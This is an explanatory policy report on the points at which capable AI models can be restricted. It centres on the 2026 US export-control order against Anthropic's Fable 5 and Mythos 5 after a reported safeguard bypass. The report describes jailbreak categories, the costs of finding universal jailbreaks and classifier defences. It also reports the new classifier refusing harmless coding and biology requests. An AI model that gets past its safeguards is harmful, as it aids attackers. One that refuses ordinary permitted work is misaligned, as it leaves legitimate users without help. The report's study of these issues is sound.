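# Where to restrict capable AI models: frontier models, open-weight models, model weights, inference providers or chips

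## At what points can a capable AI model be restricted?

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that can write text, produce code, answer questions and carry out tasks on a computer, rather than do one fixed job. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time, and only a few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A government that wants to limit who can use such models can regulate the companies that train them, the publication of finished models for download, any transfer of the file that holds a model, the companies that run models for customers, or the sale of the chips used to train and run them.

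In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, apparently because someone had bypassed a safeguard on one of them, according to legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). If that justified restricting two models, it may also justify restricting similar models or acting at another point between the chip and the user. Whether it does depends partly on what a restriction at each point can control.

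### From chips to an answer

Training and running a large model takes specialised processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and very few companies make them. LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for lawmakers, puts Nvidia's share of AI chip design at 80 to 95 percent. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of advanced chips, and ASML makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that the leading factories use. The chips are installed in data centres, and many AI developers rent computing power from the centres' owners, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

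The next stage is training, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) divides into two parts. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples, using tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. In post-training, the developer refines the model for its intended use, which includes training it to refuse dangerous requests. Post-training needs less computing power but more human labour. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

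Training an AI model produces a set of numbers called weights. The model is a network of simple connected units, and each weight is the strength of one connection. During training, software keeps adjusting the weights to reduce the model's mistakes, until together they encode whatever the model can do. Training is expensive, but anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model without repeating it. The weights can be copied like any other file.

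Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference. It also requires chips, though running one copy takes far fewer than training did. Developers have found that a model performs better when it uses more computation during inference, either by working through a problem at length before answering or by trying many times. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of an ability that would take 10^26 arithmetic operations of training in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in a model that uses more computation during inference. Existing legal thresholds, such as the 10^25 operations in the European Union's AI Act, count only the computation used in training.

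Ansari also distinguishes between the parties involved. The company that trains a model is often not the one that serves it to the public, and someone else may have retrained it in between. The users who enter the prompts are another separate party. A rule that applies to only one of these parties can leave the others unrestricted.

### Hosted models, open-weight models and jailbreaks

A developer can offer a hosted model, keeping the weights on its own servers and letting people use the model over the internet through a chat window or an interface for other software. The developer can then log requests, turn customers away, fix a fault for all users at once or switch the model off. It can also add classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers and block the ones they classify as dangerous.

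Anyone may download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1. People who run the model on their own computers are not bound by the screening a developer puts around its own service, and they can retrain the model until it stops refusing requests. "Open source" is usually the wrong name for these releases. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that many developers publish the weights but withhold the training data and code, so outsiders can change the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

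The two categories overlap. Any company with enough chips can load a published model and sell access to it, which looks to customers like any other hosted service. Companies that run their own or published models for others are called inference providers. If one stops offering a published model, the file is still available elsewhere. Secret weights can also be stolen or leaked, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of theft as of December 2025.

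A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to do what its developer's safeguards are meant to block. It may unlock one behaviour or a whole class of them. Hosted models are vulnerable too, because an attacker only needs to be able to prompt the model, not access its weights. Bengio and colleagues found that defences had improved but attackers still succeeded at a high rate. Anthropic, which had an obvious stake in the question, wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it suspects no provider can currently achieve perfect resistance. With an open-weight model, a jailbreak is often unnecessary because retraining removes the safeguards more thoroughly.

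### What an export licence does

In AI, the US government has applied export law almost entirely to chips. An export licence is official permission to send a controlled item to a particular recipient abroad. (The terms of use that a developer attaches to a downloadable model are also called a licence, but they are a private contract and hard to enforce.) The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which exports need a licence and reviews the applications. It usually sets licence requirements by public rule, but it can also impose one on a single company by letter, with immediate effect.

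A licence requirement can still allow sales, depending largely on how officials review applications. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse a licence unless the applicant persuades them to grant it, whereas under case-by-case review they weigh each sale on its facts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips bound for China and Macau. The chips still needed a licence, but applicants had a better chance of getting one.

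Licences can also carry conditions. For chip sales to China and Macau, one condition in the Federal Register caps total shipments at half the volume of the same product that the seller ships to US customers for domestic use. The buyer must also check its own customers, so that people who could not lawfully receive the chips do not use them remotely.

### Five places to act

| Where the restriction falls | What it physically controls | Who must obey |
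|---|---|---|
| All frontier models | Release and operation of the most capable models, hosted or published | The companies that train them |
| Open-weight models | Publication of weights for download | Developers who publish, and websites that carry the files |
| Model weights in general | Any copying or transfer of the weights, public or secret | Whoever holds them: the developer, its staff, its cloud company |
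| Inference providers | The servers on which a model answers requests | Companies that run models for others |
| Chips | Manufacture, sale and shipment of processors, and sometimes their rental | Chip designers, factories, exporters, data-centre operators |

Weights, inference providers and chips are points on the chain, while "all frontier models" and "open-weight models" are classes of model. Because a regulator can't seize a class, a rule about one has to work through the companies that train, publish or run the models, and it needs a definition those companies can apply. Some companies operate at several points on the chain. Google designs chips, rents out computing power, trains models and sells applications built on them, so a rule has to specify which of these activities it covers.

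Data-centre operators belong in the chip row because customers can use chips without receiving them. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that this remote access, as lawyers call it, generally means renting the computing power of chips in another company's data centre. A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extends licensing to some of this rental. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists designers, factories, exporters, data-centre operators and cloud providers among the companies with new duties. The operator of a foreign data centre needs authorisation even if it starts providing the restricted access with chips it already owns, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

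LawAI uses a wider list of seven groups of actors, which includes suppliers of training data, companies that build applications, online marketplaces and end users. Rules for these groups can prevent a good deal of harm, but some, such as requiring sellers of laboratory chemicals to check their buyers, don't make the model any less available. A government can also restrict models at several points together. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) recommends combining limits on training compute with control over access to inference and identity checks on cloud customers, arguing that an adversary would find it much harder to get around all of them at once.

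### Two dangers

People who want to restrict AI models usually have one of two dangers in mind, and they can easily defend a measure aimed at one by citing the other.

One risk is misuse, in which an individual or small group uses a capable model to break into computer systems or make a biological weapon, relying on the model for skills they lack. They need only a downloaded copy of the model, or access to a hosted service and a jailbreak that works for long enough.

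The other danger is that a rival state builds or obtains AI strong enough to shift the military balance or to control its own population more tightly. In the American debate, that state is nearly always China. Training a model at that level takes a large number of chips, skilled engineers and time, but it doesn't require anyone to publish anything.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, drew the same distinction in a July 2026 company statement. He ranked the threat from a rival state first, and misuse second alongside models that do not reliably behave as intended. The most dangerous model, he suggested, might be one trained in secret and given only to China's army and security ministry. A rule about publishing weights would not affect that model. A filter that stops an American chatbot from explaining how to culture a pathogen may hold back a lone attacker but makes no difference to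 a ministry with its own model. Amodei has a commercial stake, since Anthropic sells hosted models in competition with free downloads, but LawAI also treats threats from states and non-state actors separately.

The two dangers partly overlap. Criminals can download a model published by a state-backed laboratory, and a state's hackers can open an account with an American provider under a false name. A foreign developer can also use ordinary customer access to support a national programme through distillation, which means training its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Still, a measure that works against one danger needs a separate argument that it works against the other.

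### Five tests

The same five questions apply to every row of the table.

1. Which danger does it meet, and how much of it? The quantity that matters is marginal risk, the risk that a model adds beyond what people can already do with other available tools. Taking away one of ten equivalent tools achieves little. Bengio and colleagues warn that marginal risk is hard to estimate, and that a series of small increases, each acceptable on its own, can add up to a large one.

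2. Can it be undone? This applies to the restriction and also to the decision not to restrict. An agency can withdraw an order, and a provider can switch a hosted model back on. Nobody can recall published weights. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete their copies, which puts off casual users, but anyone who kept the file can pass it on. Acting in advance is therefore worth more where the harm is permanent, though it means predicting the harm correctly.

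3. How do people evade it? Some will smuggle or lie about who they are. Many will do nothing illegal and simply move to the nearest unrestricted source, an effect known as displacement. LawAI notes that where new companies can enter a market easily, rules that bind only the established ones may send customers to less scrupulous suppliers. It matters, too, whether an inspector can see a violation. A shipment crossing a border is fairly easy to check, and a company's internal safety practice is not. For deterrence, the likelihood of getting caught counts for far more than the size of the penalty.

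4. What does it cost lawful users? The ability to find a hole in a piece of software serves the burglar and also the owner who wants to patch it. A company far from the final use has little means of telling them apart: the same chip can run medical research, a climate model or a weapons programme. A company that answers requests can see the request, but then it is reading its customers' questions, and that is a cost as well.

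5. What law supports it? A government needs a statute that reaches the item or activity, and an agency with the staff and expertise to enforce it. The existence of a rule does not settle the matter. Before the November 2026 rule on remote access, BIS had advised that providing computing capacity fell outside the export regulations, and it had backed a bill in Congress to extend its powers. WilmerHale reads that history as a sign that the agency itself thought it needed a new statute.

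## What happened when the US government restricted one model over a jailbreak?

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of vetted organisations could use it to defend computer systems. Three days later, the Commerce Department restricted both, and Anthropic shut them off for every customer. The department withdrew the restriction on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

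### The warning from Amazon

Officials had been uneasy about these models since April, when Anthropic introduced an earlier version called Mythos Preview. It could find unknown flaws in software and combine several into a working attack on its own. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic first gave it to 12 American technology and finance companies so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. This programme, Project Glasswing, then added about 40 more US companies, and the administration approved another 111 organisations, many of them overseas.

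The Washington Post reported that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A person close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. The Post reported that the episode still damaged trust, and that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

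The warning about Fable 5 came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, which has put at least $13 billion into the company and supplies much of its computing power. Amazon's researchers found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past a safeguard and drew out information useful for attacking software, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They urged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. Two people familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy also said he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every company's frontier models.

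Amazon has said little in public. Its spokesperson said "it's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks" and declined to share details. Fortune (2026) could not establish whether Amazon had run the tests on its own initiative, though an unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked for Amazon's views on the model. Amazon's opinion of the flaw's severity is therefore unknown. If Jassy did speak about all frontier models, he may not have been asking for action against this one alone.

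### The order of 12 June

On the Friday, administration officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, one of them told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without further detail. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and the models were offline by about 10 p.m. President Trump had approved the decision, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

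Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026) reprints Bloomberg's account. Until further notice, Anthropic needed an individual licence to export or transfer either model to "any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, wherever they were. The requirement included deemed exports, which are releases of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States that the law treats as exports. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no reason for the restriction.

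Lawyers call this kind of BIS notice to a single company an "is informed" letter. Lutnick cited a regulation about military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries that includes China and Russia. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, he nevertheless restricted access for foreign nationals of every country, and he did not identify any military-intelligence use that the models would serve. (Lawyers also dispute whether answering someone's prompt is an export at all.)

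A foreign national, for this purpose, is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order covered citizens of allied countries, foreign residents of the United States and some of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality at login, and it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

Checking users at login would not have been enough, because many businesses had built the models into their own software, where an automated tool can send a request without anyone logging in. The National Law Review (2026) advised these businesses to trace every route by which a foreign employee's work might reach a restricted model. It called the order the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

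Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted Fable 5 off the market for Americans as well, and used export law because it was readily available. The sequence of events supports this reading, since both sides say officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the model altogether before they sent an order about foreigners.

### Two accounts of the same flaw

David Sacks, a presidential adviser and formerly Trump's AI czar, gave the administration's fullest public explanation in a post the next day. He presented it as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government, so it is partly second-hand. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports the post, and Rozenshtein quotes more of it. Anthropic gave its side in public statements and through people close to the company.

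| Point in dispute | Sacks | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| What the bypass gave a user | The "operability of a cyber weapon" | A few minor software flaws that were already known |
| What officials asked for | Fix the bypass or withdraw the model | Take both models down in 90 minutes, with no details of the threat |
| Why the model stayed up | Anthropic put its consumer product ahead of safety | The finding was narrow and showed no fault in the safety system |
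| How to end the dispute | Anthropic patches the bypass, then the government lifts the controls | The two sides clear up a misunderstanding |

The two sides agree that someone got past a safeguard, that officials asked Anthropic to act before they sent the letter, and that Anthropic kept the model running. They disagree about how dangerous the result was.

Much of that disagreement concerns a "proof of concept", code that demonstrates how to exploit a flaw. Security teams use such code to understand and repair the flaw, but an attacker can start from it too. People familiar with Amazon's concerns said they centred on Fable 5's ability to write proofs of concept, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). On the day of the order, Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and did not mention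 proofs of concept. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, added that in one case the model had also written one. Anthropic maintains that weaker models on the market could write the same code.

Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. She thought the researchers had asked the questions any defender would ask. Anthropic gave her the report, which is a reason for some caution, but she is well qualified to judge because, according to CyberScoop, she had given technical advice on the Wassenaar arrangement, under which dozens of countries coordinate their export controls.

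It is harder to settle who behaved unreasonably. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times of the planned release and that officials had not objected. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" and said there would have been no order if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access. Anthropic did know about the finding from Amazon, regardless of what officials told it on the Friday. But the improved filter it eventually installed was not ready until more than two weeks later. If the deadline really was 90 minutes, Anthropic had no time for a proper repair and could only withdraw the model or refuse.

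### Other reasons for the order

Other officials gave reasons that fixing Fable 5 would not have addressed. One told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national-security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Semafor reported that the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and feared that the group might copy its abilities through distillation. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had not raised Chinese access in conversations about the jailbreak.

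The jailbreak alone does not explain well why the government restricted Mythos 5. That version already had fewer safeguards to bypass, and Anthropic chose which organisations could use it. A better explanation is that the government feared one of those organisations might pass access to someone else. Lutnick later wrote that his department had evaluated "diversion risks", the usual export-control term for goods or technology reaching an unauthorised recipient. The administration probably had more than one worry, and Sacks described only the one that Anthropic could fix alone.

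In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, answered questions about the order before the House Foreign Affairs Committee. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny Jassy's role. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model." When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre elsewhere in the Commerce Department. He also said the order had not gone through an interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but BIS does not need their approval for an "is informed" letter.

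Kessler's answer doesn't explain the timing. Jassy spoke to Bessent on Thursday and Lutnick's letter went out on Friday, so any evaluation of the bypass itself took about a day. Officials might have relied on earlier work, since Anthropic says the US government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. They would have learned about the model in general from that work, but not about Amazon's technique.

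### How the controls came off

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks were deadlocked. Herrera and Nolan write that, according to press accounts, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, calls that standard unattainable in practice. By 18 June, Politico was reporting work on a deal to restore access and set up a joint way of judging future jailbreaks.

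Mythos 5 came back first, while Fable 5 stayed restricted. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees or to Anthropic's own foreign employees. He cited "significant progress" and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government released the less protected version before the more protected one, which makes sense if it cared mainly about who was using the model. It knew who the listed organisations were, but Fable 5 was open to anyone, so its safety depended much more on its filters.

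Four days later, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models in a second letter, which Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes. He wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to further partners, but it kept consulting the government about which ones should have it.

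The main technical change was a new classifier. Fable 5's classifiers already blocked clearly harmful requests and ambiguous ones that might serve attack or defence. They also blocked some requests that were probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. With a wide margin, a user who gets past the classifiers is more likely to obtain something harmless than something dangerous. Anthropic had made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It classes the Amazon technique as a minor jailbreak, one that unlocks requests in the safety margin or sometimes ambiguous ones. Anthropic gives finding security flaws as an example of an ambiguous request, so a "minor" jailbreak can unlock more than obviously harmless work.

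Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. When it blocks a request, it notifies the user, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The company's figure covers only that known technique. It doesn't measure how well the classifier handles bypasses that nobody has reported yet, and Anthropic expects people to find more.

The change inconvenienced lawful users. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but didn't say how many. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days some users were complaining of tighter limits on coding tasks and refusals to answer basic biology questions. Anthropic promised to get better at telling misuse from legitimate work.

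Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". CAISI does not appear to have published a statement confirming this, so the claim rests on Anthropic's word. If it is accurate, it is awkward for the Commerce Department, because the department's own testing centre thought highly of the safeguards that the department had apparently found inadequate on 12 June.

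Alongside the repair, Anthropic made several promises to the government:

- It will give official testers early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff working beside them.
- It will tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and let them test the fixes.
- It will provide dedicated teams and computing power for joint research.
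- It will help draw up a voluntary security standard for the industry, in addition to a scale for rating jailbreaks that it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

Some of this extends testing that Anthropic had been doing with the government for nearly two years. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick mentioned a commitment to work on "protocols and standards and releases", but it is unclear whether he made any particular promise a condition of lifting the controls.

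### Objections from security experts and Congress

Two days after the order, a group of security executives led by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, asked Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to lift it. Virginia Business initially counted more than 50 signatories to the group's open letter, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* later counted more than a hundred, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google. According to SC Media, the signatories wrote that models of this class were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that the bypass had only allowed the model to check code for security problems. They believed the government had taken the best tools away from defenders while attackers would carry on as before.

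These people use such tools or sell services built on them, so they had an interest in getting them back. They also know better than most what a defender does with a proof of concept. Their argument is strongest on the jailbreak. It doesn't address the fear of diversion, because a defender's need for Mythos 5 doesn't guarantee that every organisation with access will keep it secure.

Objections in Congress were mostly about procedure. Four House members, Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what tests the order was based on, whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to respond, who would decide when to restore access, and what the factual basis was for the supposed military-intelligence risk. Kessler's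 testimony later settled one point, confirming that there had been no review across agencies. Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that restrictions on exporting frontier models may sometimes be warranted, but only through a transparent process with clear rules.

Anthropic's position was close to Warner's. Days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in an essay that the government should be able to block a model if outside testing showed unacceptable risks. He also asked for protection against political favouritism, Rozenshtein notes. Sacks criticised the company, writing that it had itself lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. Anthropic could support a power to block models and still oppose a particular use of it, but its support made it harder to object to the government stepping in at all.

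### Was the jailbreak the real reason?

Some observers suspected that the government acted out of a grudge against Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had wanted a contract that let it use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic insisted on excluding autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. When they couldn't agree, the administration told federal agencies to stop using the models and labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which barred defence contractors from using its models in Pentagon work. Herrera and Nolan write that no US business had received that label before. Anthropic sued, and the two sides were still in court in June, according to Defense One (2026).

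After the June order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon was right to throw Anthropic out. Rozenshtein notes that the government also reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable cyber abilities. An administration official told Axios this was because no other model had reached the level of Mythos. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the earlier disputes.

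The record only partly supports the suspicion that the government was punishing Anthropic. The complaint came from Amazon, which stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered, and the security agencies were worried about Mythos before the jailbreak. The government lifted the order after 18 days, and none of the published terms concerned weapons, surveillance or the Pentagon contract. If the administration had been intent on punishment, it would have had little reason to lift the order so soon. Ill feeling may still have made officials quicker to send the letter and less willing to accept Anthropic's explanation, and nothing published so far rules that out.

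### After the order

The order had some lasting effects. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Fable model is back* that customers, especially in Europe, began to see American frontier models as unsafe to rely on for anything essential, and that more US businesses were discussing open models they could run themselves. He gives no figures for how many switched.

The government also did not replace the order with a general rule. An executive order of 2 June had already called for a voluntary scheme under which developers could give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release. OpenAI went through government reviews of its models that summer and called the reviews unsustainable, according to Axios. In July, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could make the next company come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal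 to limit the dissemination of the models".

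## If one jailbroken model is restricted, which others does the same reason cover?

The Commerce Department restricted two models in June without stating a rule that other companies could apply to their own. In its statement on the day of the order, Anthropic understood the government to mean that a single narrow jailbreak was enough reason to recall a model. It objected that applying this standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

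If officials restrict one model because it has a certain feature, consistency requires them to restrict every other model with that feature, point to a difference that matters, or give up the reason. This argument is about what would justify a restriction, not about whether officials who restrict one model will go on to restrict the rest.

The same reasoning can also support a halt to all releases. Anthropic assumed that readers would find such a halt absurd and so reject the standard, but someone who thinks frontier models are too dangerous to release could welcome the halt. An agency can be consistent without acting against every model on the same day, since it can start with the worst case.

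The government claimed that Fable 5 was different. Sacks likened the result of the bypass to a working cyber weapon, and another official said no other model had reached the level of Mythos. If they were right, a minor jailbreak of a weaker model would not be comparable. So the argument depends on whether the bypass gave users anything they couldn't get from other models.

### Anthropic's test of eight other models

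Anthropic checked whether less capable models could find the flaws that Amazon's researchers had found with Fable 5 and reproduce the one exploit demonstration. It reports that its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight Chinese model, could all identify the same flaws. It lists eight models that reproduced the exploit demonstration: Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and five older Claude models, including the small, cheap Haiku 4.5.

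If that is correct, losing access to Fable 5 would not hinder an attacker in this particular work. But Anthropic ran the test itself, during a dispute over its own product, and its post omits the prompts, success rates and number of attempts. No outside group appears to have published a repeat of the test.

The closest thing to an outside check is Katie Moussouris's reading of the Amazon report. She says she is the only external expert to have read it, according to Techzine's *'Fix this code'*, and she denies that any jailbreak took place. In an interview with The Atlantic, quoted by Willison (2026), she said Fable 5 declined to review some deliberately insecure code for security problems but agreed to fix it. She called this "the model working as intended" and said Anthropic was not paying her. Her opinion bears on how serious the finding was, but it doesn't confirm Anthropic's comparison,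 because she did not run the other models.

The comparison also can't show which model is strongest, because every model passed and Anthropic describes the flaws as simple and already known. Fable 5 didn't stand out on these exercises, but they don't show what the same technique would have gotten it to do on harder code.

That matters because finding flaws is not what made officials nervous about Mythos. In early July Kahn discussed a security firm's claim that GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, had equalled Mythos. The firm's researchers seemed to mean that GLM-5.2 found many of the same flaws, which several public models can do. Kahn argues that Mythos stands out because it can chain flaws into a working attack and carry out the attack on its own. Anthropic says the Amazon technique unlocked neither ability. The eight-model test is consistent with Anthropic's claim but doesn't prove it.

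A better test would use variants of the technique on harder targets, and someone other than Anthropic would run it. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes a similar test. The government's AI testing centre, CAISI, and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants of it and run it against models from across the industry before anyone decided on a response.

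### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

How much a jailbreak matters depends on what the safeguard was blocking. In July Anthropic published the four categories into which Fable 5's classifiers sort cybersecurity requests:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a water system. The classifiers should block all of these.
- High-risk work that professional testers and criminals both do, such as developing exploits. Anthropic blocks this too, until it has better ways of limiting access to people it can trust.
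- Low-risk work that mostly helps defenders. Many requests get through, but the classifiers still block a large share as a safety margin.
- Benign work such as debugging or fixing known flaws. Any blocking here is probably a mistake.

Anthropic distinguishes two kinds of jailbreak that are more serious than minor ones. It usually rates a narrow harmful jailbreak as low to moderate in severity because it unlocks only one specific dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour.

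A wider safety margin blocks more harmless work, and getting a model to do that work anyway can be reported as a jailbreak. A model with a wide margin can therefore have more reported jailbreaks than one with careless safeguards. Moussouris also objects to wide margins, complaining of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders" while foreign attackers carry on.

CNAS and Anthropic define a "universal" jailbreak differently. CNAS uses the term to mean that the same added text works on many different requests, potentially in unrelated fields. Anthropic requires that the jailbreak unlock an entire class of harmful behaviours, which could all lie within cybersecurity. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that Anthropic was drafting a severity scale with other companies, partly to agree on a standard definition. A legal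 rule that used the word without defining it would invite an argument over every case.

### How well do safeguards hold?

Kumari, in *Explained*, cites an Anthropic test of 10,000 jailbreak prompts in which classifiers cut the success rate from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. CNAS reports that by January 2026, testers had spent more than 1,700 hours trying to break Anthropic's defences and had found some limited jailbreaks but no universal one.

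Attackers then caught up. In February the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, developed a stronger attack method that needs no access to a model's internal workings. In April AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. According to Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5, AISI found a jailbreak for single exchanges with that model within hours and extended it to longer, many-step tasks within days. Anthropic still maintained on 30 June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, so AISI's jailbreak presumably unlocked too little to meet the company's definition.

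The research nonprofit FAR.AI announced the most useful independent comparison in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). Its researchers combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques and ran 1,500 attacks on each of four leading models. They counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one field, such as biology or cybersecurity.

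| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | More than $14,200 |

FAR.AI ran these tests after Anthropic had installed its new classifier, so they don't settle how strong Fable 5's safeguards were on 12 June. A zero also means only that this search found nothing. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Still, the gap in cost matters. Practically any model has some jailbreak, so a regulator learns little from hearing that one exists, but a universal jailbreak that costs less than $60 to find is a much better reason to worry.

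### A scale for severity

Anthropic's July post also contained a draft scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, running from CJS-0 to CJS-4. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four questions and adds up the results:

1. Capability gain: how far does it take an attacker beyond the tools already available?
2. Breadth: on how many different targets or kinds of attack does it work?
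3. Ease of weaponization: how much effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
4. Discoverability: how easily can an attacker get hold of the technique?

Capability gain matters most, because if it is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Assessors can raise the total but not lower it. They might raise it, for instance, when a narrow jailbreak has exposed a serious, previously unknown flaw in widely used software.

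In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic co-founded, published a similar scheme. Tom's Hardware noted the strong resemblance in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write it. The Forum's version scores each of four factors from zero to three and again gives capability gain the greatest weight. The Forum took comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the scheme before then.

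On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score zero for capability gain and so rate CJS-0. On Sacks's description, it would score near the top. The scale can't resolve that disagreement, because the two sides dispute the capability gain itself, which an assessor has to enter first. Anthropic also benefits from its scale putting so much weight on the question where its own case is strongest. That doesn't make it a bad question. CNAS proposes a different set of four criteria, which also includes whether the unlocked abilities were already available elsewhere.

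### Four rules applied to the same models

Suppose a regulator in June 2026 had wanted a general rule that could justify restricting Fable 5. There were at least four candidates:

- Any-jailbreak rule: restrict every model with a known jailbreak.
- Marginal-risk rule: restrict a model if its jailbreak gives attackers something they could not already get elsewhere.
- Universal-jailbreak rule: restrict a highly capable model if it has a universal jailbreak.
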